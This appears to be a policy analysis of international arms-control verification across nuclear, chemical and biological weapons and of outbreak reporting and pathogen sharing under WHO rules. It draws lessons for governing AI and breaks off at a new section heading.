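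The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,241 in January 2025. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) attributes the later figure to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Treaties account for only part of the decline. The Cold War also ended, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching pledges that nobody verified. The treaties limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but inspectors never checked whether the warheads themselves were dismantled.

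### How the limits came apart

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. Inspections under the treaty had ended on schedule in 2001, so they could not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019, and its officials also complained that the treaty did not restrain China. The five-year delay fits a complaint by NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to preserve the negotiating process.

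New START's inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the size of the two largest arsenals. In November President Trump said he would discuss nuclear disarmament on a visit to China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

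China's growing arsenal makes a replacement harder to negotiate. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States now has to deter two nuclear peers, Russia and China, which may respond to different threats. If all three countries had 1,500 warheads each, the United States would face 3,000, although it might not need to match that total to deter an attack. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, is more hopeful, noting that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

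The members of the NPT met in April and May 2026 to review it and, as in 2015 and 2022, failed to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran clashed throughout, though the chair did not say who had blocked agreement. Negotiators had already cut a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START, along with any expression of concern about North Korea's programme.

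The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, and one failed review conference is weak evidence that it is collapsing, because any of its 191 parties can block a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time a conference failed. Repeated failure still damages the treaty, because most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons partly in return for a promise of disarmament.

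### What AI may lack

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on scarce fissile material, which countries usually make slowly in a few large plants. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing this material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs. For the second, inspectors could need access to many military bases. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they also run ordinary commercial software, and a trained model can be copied. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology.

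The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also gave governments a common understanding of what they were trying to prevent. Wasil considers such a consensus necessary for an institution like the IAEA to emerge, but experts still disagree about the most serious dangers of AI.

Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, additional nuclear warheads also add little, so rivals can accept rough equality. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. A government that expects each improvement to bring a further advantage has less reason to accept a limit.

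Other differences favour coordination on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less. They also suggest that a bargain would have been easier if the two sides had been equally strong. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, whereas American and Chinese AI appear to be only months apart.

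The nuclear institutions took decades to build. The UN commission that considered Baruch's plan lasted until 1952, and the IAEA followed in 1957, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The NPT took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and the Additional Protocol came in 1997. Meanwhile, the number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

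## Detecting violations: chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons programs give inspectors much less to count than nuclear programs, which need fissile material. Governments have tried two approaches to this problem. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 relies almost entirely on its members' word, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an agency to check declarations, visit factories and watch the destruction of weapons. Comparing the two gives some idea of what inspectors add, but the treaties differ in other ways too. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect, and governments finished negotiating the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when they were unusually willing to admit foreigners.

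| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Declarations | Compulsory, and inspectors check them | Annual and voluntary, and nobody checks them |
| Routine inspections | About 240 industrial sites in a normal year | None |
| What an accuser can do | Demand an inspection anywhere in the accused country | Ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council |
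| Permanent staff | About 500 | 4 |

### How chemical inspection works

Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary industrial uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. A country may hold a toxic chemical for peaceful purposes, in types and amounts that suit those purposes, but not to poison people. Three lists of chemicals determine what members must declare and how closely inspectors watch it. A poison on none of the lists is still illegal as a weapon, so the ban covers chemicals its drafters never thought of.

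The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks its members' declarations. Members must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories, and must report every year on industrial plants that handle listed chemicals or make certain others in bulk. Inspectors usually give a few days' notice, then compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection. At 240 visits a year, visiting each of them once would take roughly 20 years, though the OPCW visits riskier plants more often. Routine visits make it risky to misuse declared plants but are a poor way to find undeclared ones.

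The convention provides challenge inspections for hidden sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country must give the team some access within four and a half days of its arrival, but it can cover equipment, switch off computers and close some rooms to protect unrelated secrets.

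No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect nearly 30 years ago. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused might clean up the site before inspectors arrived, claim to be innocent and demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge may still deter some cheating, though it deters less if nobody ever uses it. The United States also weakened the system with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and with rules that forbid inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

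The OPCW has been most successful at supervising the destruction of declared weapons. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors measured the stocks, sealed the stores and monitored the destruction plants until none of the declared weapons remained. This meant that Russia and the United States did not have to take each other's word that the stocks had been destroyed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline. Disputes over cost and the safety of people living near the plants caused much of the American delay.

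### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, outside Damascus, in August 2013. The attack killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, all of which left the country within a year, during a civil war. Inspectors made the removal possible, but Syria would not have agreed to it without the threat of force.

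Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting to let the agency itself identify those responsible for attacks. Its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several, including one that killed 43 people in Douma.

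Naming the culprit brought little punishment. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, three years after Douma. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer afterwards, but by then the government was winning the war and had less use for such attacks. For a decade, OPCW inspectors doubted President Bashar al-Assad's declaration of his chemical programme but could not settle the matter. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW then said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

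Russia's case is more awkward for the OPCW, which confirmed in September 2017 that the country had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. OPCW members added Novichoks to the lists in 2019. The next year a similar poison nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

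Inspectors find it almost impossible to detect an amount of poison just large enough for one person, but keeping so little gives a country no great military advantage, so the verified destruction of Russia's stockpile was still worthwhile. Scientists could identify the poisons used, but it was difficult to punish a government that held a veto in the Security Council or had an ally that did.

### A ban without inspectors

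The Biological Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose. Members may not develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, so the same culture of bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war.

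Governments accepted this ban without inspectors partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, before the treaty existed. Britain had proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately because armies valued chemical weapons more and agreement on those would take longer. Governments did not agree on a chemical weapons ban for another two decades.

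In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to send one another annual reports on high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and similar matters. Only a little over half have done so in recent years. Fluegel (2025) compares the convention to a gentleman's agreement in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. A member that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but nobody has standing authority to investigate secret production of biological weapons.

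Accusations therefore tend to remain one government's word against another's. The Washington Times (2025) describes an American government report that raised concerns about research in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The concerns may be well founded, but other members have no neutral body to ask for a finding, as OPCW members had over Syria.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Common estimates are that the whole programme employed as many as 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

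Western intelligence agencies had suspicions, particularly after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this believable. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. The team showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. It documented at least 66 deaths, though other estimates exceed 100.

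The West learned the size of the programme only from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, when the convention had been in force for 14 years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation to be a sham. If Soviet leaders believed it too, the lack of inspection not only hid Soviet cheating but also kept them from seeing that the Americans were complying. But the belief was also a convenient excuse, and leaders who wanted the weapons might have ignored good evidence of American compliance.

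After Pasechnik's revelations, Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites in 1991. The hosts were evasive, but the visitors saw enough to strengthen their suspicions. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Disputes over access ended the visits within a few years, and Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

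### Why biology is harder to inspect

A biological weapons programme can be far smaller than the Soviet one, which makes it easier to hide. Checking quantities also gives much less reassurance than it does with nuclear material or even chemicals, because living material reproduces. An auditor can establish that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but a laboratory that has destroyed its stock of a germ can grow it again from a tiny sample.

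Intent is even harder to detect. Researchers who develop a vaccine or test a protective mask may need the dangerous agent itself. Fluegel points out that the same equipment and processes can be used to make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which. He adds that some specialists increasingly suspect that true verification is impossible.

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose that inspectors visit 10,000 laboratories, of which 5 are doing forbidden work. If they recognise 80 per cent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the innocent ones, they will have about 204 suspects, of which only 4 are violators. About 98 per cent of the suspects would therefore be innocent. If a second, closer visit kept all 4 violators on the list and cleared 95 per cent of the innocent suspects, about 10 innocent laboratories would remain. But the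 second visit would require the deeper access that companies and defence laboratories most want to refuse.

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can find a biological programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used. Confronted with this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and it disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. The inspectors compared trade records, sites and interviews until Iraq's account no longer made sense, so they did not have to prove intent from any one site. But they needed four years, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no great power would accept.

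### The protocol that failed

Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes persuaded many governments that the convention needed verification. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories. A new agency would have visited some declared sites at random and others to clear up doubts about a declaration. It could also have investigated a suspected violation at a member's request.

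In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft protocol and said that changes to the text could not fix it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could pass off illegal work as legal or do it at an undeclared site. They also said inspectors would learn about American defences against germs and the trade secrets of the world's largest biotechnology industry. And they feared that other members would use the protocol to attack export controls on sensitive equipment.

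Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violation. It would have forced a cheat to keep a false story consistent across declarations, visits and questions, and given others a lawful way to follow up suspicions. They also argued that inspections need not expose secrets, citing the chemical industry, which had adapted to inspectors, and trial visits in several countries where hosts had protected confidential material. The reply about secrecy was stronger, because even some American specialists who wanted inspections thought that the draft's brief visits by small teams would discover little.

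That September the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that the government had left out of its annual declarations. Critics suspected that the United States had rejected the protocol to protect them. American officials said that the work was defensive and legal, and that disclosing it would have shown enemies where the country was vulnerable. The critics and the officials could both be right. The episode shows how defensive research can alarm other countries when they cannot verify its purpose for themselves.

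The American refusal ended more than six years of negotiations, though other members also had serious objections to parts of the draft and could let the United States take the blame. Members did not seriously return to verification for two decades.

### The talks in Geneva

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen it. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, science and help for poorer countries, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), written by its chairman, has modest immediate aims. It would create another group to develop an inspection system, with a mandate to consider compulsory declarations, visits, investigations of alleged violations and perhaps a permanent agency. That group would also work by consensus, and it would report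 to a conference that members expect to hold in 2032.

Other parts of the draft could take effect sooner. A scientific body would advise members on new developments, with experts serving as individuals, not national delegates. A second body would organise help with the peaceful uses of biology, which many developing countries regard as what they get in return for joining the convention. The draft would also raise the convention's permanent staff from four to seven.

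The group missed its December 2025 deadline, and members gave it three more weeks of meetings in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, describes the second of those weeks, in August. Delegations began the week by reopening passages they had already accepted in informal talks. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, adjourned early and told them to go home and decide whether they wanted to be serious.

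By the end of the week, delegations had formally or informally accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, though no part binds anyone until they agree on the whole. On the second-to-last day, they still disagreed about whether any measures resulting from future verification talks could be legally binding. On the last day, they settled most of what those talks should cover. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the compromise followed the convention's own definition of what it bans, which let delegations avoid saying what inspectors might look at.

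Trade has been at least as divisive as inspection. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters insist on their right to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, reports progress on the scientific body but continuing deadlock over export controls. Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections to the draft as a whole, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention. The United States has also objected, for example to letting non-members such as the European Union pay into the assistance fund.

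Members scheduled the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a full review of the convention in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol the natural candidate, since investigations of alleged attacks would fall within its scope, but it covers only the use of weapons, not their secret production.

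### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel saw an opportunity, since American officials had been unenthusiastic about verification for a generation, and Russia called the idea brilliant. He did not expect AI to solve the technical problem, but hoped the president's interest would bring the convention money and attention.

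Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), whose author has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that the American government published no plan and submitted no paper to the working group. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI. In August 2026 the American delegation again questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

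Software might well help inspectors compare trade records, publications and declarations, as they did in Iraq, but on a scale that people cannot manage. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* predicts that it would improve how the convention's members collect and interpret information, but would not replace a verification system, which they have never agreed to create. A program could identify a laboratory whose purchases do not fit its stated work, but inspectors would still need the right to visit it, and the accused government would have to trust a program that its rivals might have built.

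### Norm or lack of interest?

Guthrie considers the Biological Weapons Convention an underrated success and gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons less widespread than many people feared. The obvious alternative explanation is that most armies did not want them. Nixon's decision to give them up without a treaty or inspectors supports this. So does the fact that governments insisted on elaborate checks for chemical weapons, which they thought useful in battle, but not for biological weapons.

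Lack of interest cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons even though it already had thousands of nuclear ones, and Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes. The secrecy of these programmes is the best evidence that the norm had some force. A government that must hide a weapon cannot easily train its troops to use it or threaten anyone with it, and it risks disgrace if a scientist defects. But the norm did not stop any of the three from starting. Low military value probably explains why most states stayed out, while the treaty made it harder and riskier for the exceptions to continue.

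Chemical weapons inspectors did not stop determined cheats either, as Syria and Russia showed, but they made it possible for rivals to disarm together and for the rest of the world to establish what had happened after an attack. The biological convention offers neither benefit, which has been tolerable largely because so few of its members wanted the weapons. At the August meeting, Meyer cited recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses unknown in nature. If such work produced weapons that armies could aim and control, more members might want them, and the ban would be at risk.

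## Getting countries to report outbreaks and share pathogens

Governments have hidden outbreaks and withheld pathogen samples, even though no government wants a natural epidemic. A country that reports an outbreak early helps every other country but can lose tourists and export orders within days. Companies can start work on a vaccine once they have a virus sample, but the country that supplied it may be among the last to receive doses.

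### Why a government might stay silent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country reporting an outbreak loses 10 in trade and travel and gains 4 from foreign help, a net loss of 6. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless others find out. In that case it loses the same 10, plus another 2 because nobody trusts it. If q is the chance of discovery, reporting is the better choice when

12q > 6, or q > 0.5

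If foreign help were worth 7 instead of 4, a chance of discovery above 0.25 would be enough to make reporting the better choice. Rules can therefore encourage reporting either by making discovery more likely or by reducing what a country loses by reporting.

SARS, which killed 774 people, showed the harm that can follow when a country delays reporting an outbreak. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until the following February. Later that month an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

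WHO's members responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations in 2005. The old version required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new one, in force since June 2007, covers any event that might become an international emergency. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual event. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

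The 2005 regulations make secrecy riskier by letting WHO act on news reports and other unofficial sources. WHO can ask a government to respond to a rumour within 24 hours, and can warn other countries if the government refuses to cooperate. To make reporting less damaging for the country that does it, the regulations require other countries to avoid unnecessary restrictions and to justify strict measures that go beyond WHO's advice, but a country that breaks these rules faces no penalty.

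### How the regulations performed

| Outbreak | First known cases | WHO learned of it | WHO declared an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Early 2009 | April 2009 | 25 April 2009 |
| Ebola in West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 |

Mexico reported its H1N1 outbreak promptly and suffered economically as a result. Some countries suspended flights or banned Mexican pork, although WHO advised against travel restrictions and people do not catch the virus from eating pork. Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith later estimated that Mexico lost about $2.8 billion in tourism.

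In the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, much of the early delay came from a lack of laboratories. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before a laboratory in France identified it. Governments had promised to build the capacity to detect outbreaks by 2012, but by 2014 only 64 had told WHO that they had done so. After the virus was identified, WHO waited more than four months to declare an emergency. In 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, called that delay unjustifiable. It also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. The panel wanted incentives for prompt reporting and some way to discourage excessive restrictions.

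WHO learned of COVID-19 much faster, partly because its staff spotted a public notice from the city of Wuhan. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received a reply two days later. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by 5 January, but no genome was public until 11 January, when the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team released one without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

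Two reviews in May 2021 placed the blame differently. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, thought the regulations slowed action. It concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January, and that most governments wasted February even after WHO had declared one. A WHO review committee found the regulations largely sound and said that many countries had applied them only in part or had deliberately ignored them. Earlier reporting would have helped little if governments had also spent the extra days waiting.

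The rule against unnecessary travel restrictions is hard to keep because restrictions sometimes work. New Zealand closed its borders early and had very few COVID-19 deaths in the first two years. A government that believes a travel ban will protect its citizens is unlikely to forgo one to encourage honest reporting elsewhere. In November 2021, South Africa announced the Omicron variant, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants.

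Compensating countries that report outbreaks might work better than asking other countries to keep their borders open, but the World Bank's epidemic insurance scheme was slow to pay. It gave poor countries $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the disease had met thresholds for deaths and spread, when it was too late for early reporting. The money was for fighting the disease and did not cover lost trade.

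Governments amended the regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help countries comply. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO (2025). They give WHO no power to punish a country or to send in investigators without its consent.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, when it had one of the world's worst human outbreaks. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the country's permission. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not get the vaccine, because rich countries had reserved most of the likely supply. Critics answered that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because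 scientists might miss a mutation that let the virus spread between people.

The dispute took four years to settle. Under WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, countries send samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses to a network of laboratories, and manufacturers that want the samples sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker might promise to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or to reserve that much at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay $28 million a year, about half of its running costs.

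No flu pandemic has yet tested these promises. The framework also covers only influenza. A manufacturer's duties begin when it receives a physical sample, which modern vaccine makers may not need. In January 2020 the American company Moderna and US government scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the published genome.

### COVAX

No comparable arrangement existed when COVID-19 arrived. In 2020 WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research fund CEPI created COVAX to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover about a fifth of the people in each participating country. But rich countries made their own deals first. Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted almost 7.5 billion doses that governments had reserved by November 2020, just over half of them for high-income countries with 14 per cent of the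 world's population.

COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 as infections soared at home. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in those countries if each had met COVAX's target of vaccinating a fifth of its population by the end of 2021.

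COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. But many of the doses arrived after the worst waves, when some countries no longer had enough clinics or enough willing people to use them.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly of member states adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to settle the terms of sharing before the next emergency. It is the second treaty of its kind in WHO's history, after the tobacco convention of 2003, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. Article 12, in the text published by The World and Japan Database (2025), puts rapid sharing of pathogens and fair sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating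 manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices.

Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had provided a fifth of its doses, the total would have been about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

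Negotiators left the details, including who counts as a participating manufacturer, to an annex they have not finished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, under the resolution published by WHO (2025). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

Much of the dispute is about contracts. Developing countries want users of a pathogen or its genetic sequence to accept binding duties when they get access, and in December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts for this. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that regional groups called for contracts again at the September 2026 talks, while the European Union opposed what its negotiator called a "transactional approach". But the EU's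 own proposal also includes binding contracts, as Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. The EU and other industrialised countries object to imposing the full duties on every user from the earliest stages of research, which they fear would slow science, burden small companies and push users towards sources outside the system.

The African countries' "federated" model would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they supply. Manufacturers would sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before gaining access. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different routes of access for different users.

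Anonymous access to sequences could undo either bargain. Developed countries favour it, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Moderna designed its vaccine from a sequence. With anonymous access, a company could do the same without anyone being able to show where it got the data or what it owed. Requiring users to register need not prevent fast sharing. GISAID, a database that makes users identify themselves, received more than 15 million coronavirus genomes. But GISAID's users do not have to provide vaccines or money in return, so its success does not address the EU's worry about contracts.

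The guaranteed 20 per cent applies only once WHO has declared a pandemic emergency. The agreement leaves the annex to set what manufacturers must provide in smaller international emergencies, when a vaccine might still stop the disease from spreading widely. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some rich countries wanted samples from such outbreaks without promising products in return. A delegate from a developing country, quoted anonymously, said his side could not accept a duty to share on those terms. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests.

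The same dispute extends to how quickly countries should report. Many countries, especially rich ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic agreement talks get five more negotiating days* reports that the African region rejected the draft by the officials leading the talks in March. Another round ended on 1 May without agreement. The Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027. It also told negotiators to produce binding contracts, which makes it harder for rich countries to offer only voluntary help.

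Negotiators ended the round of 2–13 November 2026 without a final text, but reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Three more rounds will follow between January and March. Negotiators have reported progress after earlier rounds too, so the November announcement is weak evidence that they will meet the new deadline.

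### The American withdrawal

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. American negotiators took no part in the final talks on the agreement. The United States also rejected the 2024 changes to the health regulations, as noted in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The outlet objects that Canada's cabinet could ratify the agreement without a vote in parliament. The text expressly denies WHO the power to impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, though critics elsewhere have warned that WHO could use the agreement to do so.

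The most immediate effect of the American withdrawal was the loss of roughly a sixth of WHO's income. Members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025), down from an originally proposed $5.3 billion, and raised their membership fees by 20 per cent. WHO still expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Nobody can yet say how much this has slowed the detection of outbreaks, but with fewer specialists WHO is less able to investigate rumours or help countries with weak laboratories.

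The United States' absence also weakens the bargain over vaccines. American companies developed some of the most effective COVID-19 vaccines, and the US government will have no treaty duty to make them contribute. The companies could still sign contracts with WHO voluntarily, and might if that were the only way to get samples quickly. Anonymous access to sequences would remove much of that incentive.

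### Speed and bargaining power

An agreement's legal form affects how soon it can come into force. The 2005 health regulations came into force about four years after SARS because WHO regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time. The Pandemic Agreement will bind only countries that ratify it. WHO's tobacco convention, which needed 40 ratifications, took 21 months to enter into force. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in early 2029, nine years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. But the opt-out method may suit only modest duties, since governments can reject demanding ones.

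A country that supplies a sample also has to trust that it will receive vaccines later. Article 12 requires all parts of the sharing system to start operating together, but a sample can reach a laboratory in days and a vaccine takes months, so the supplying country has to act first. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the order of steps in the Baruch Plan. Contracts signed in advance reduce the risk that the vaccines won't arrive, but they bind companies, and a government can still stop a factory from exporting, as India did in 2021. The Pandemic Agreement's only limit on emergency trade measures is that they should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary.

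A poor country's threat to withhold samples is also weak during an outbreak. The country may need foreign laboratories to identify the disease, and once the virus crosses a border, someone else can sequence it. Developing countries therefore have more bargaining power before the annex is complete than they will in an emergency, so they have good reason to hold out for contracts. But delay hurts them too, because until the agreement takes effect, they are guaranteed a share of the next vaccine only if the disease is influenza.

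AI companies would have some of the same incentives to hide accidents, since the first to disclose a dangerous fault could lose customers while rivals with the same fault stayed quiet. But a company could often report a fault to regulators and other developers in confidence, whereas a government can seldom keep an outbreak confidential while warning travellers and doctors. The harm from reporting may therefore be easier to reduce for AI.

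## Controlling hazardous biological research and supplies

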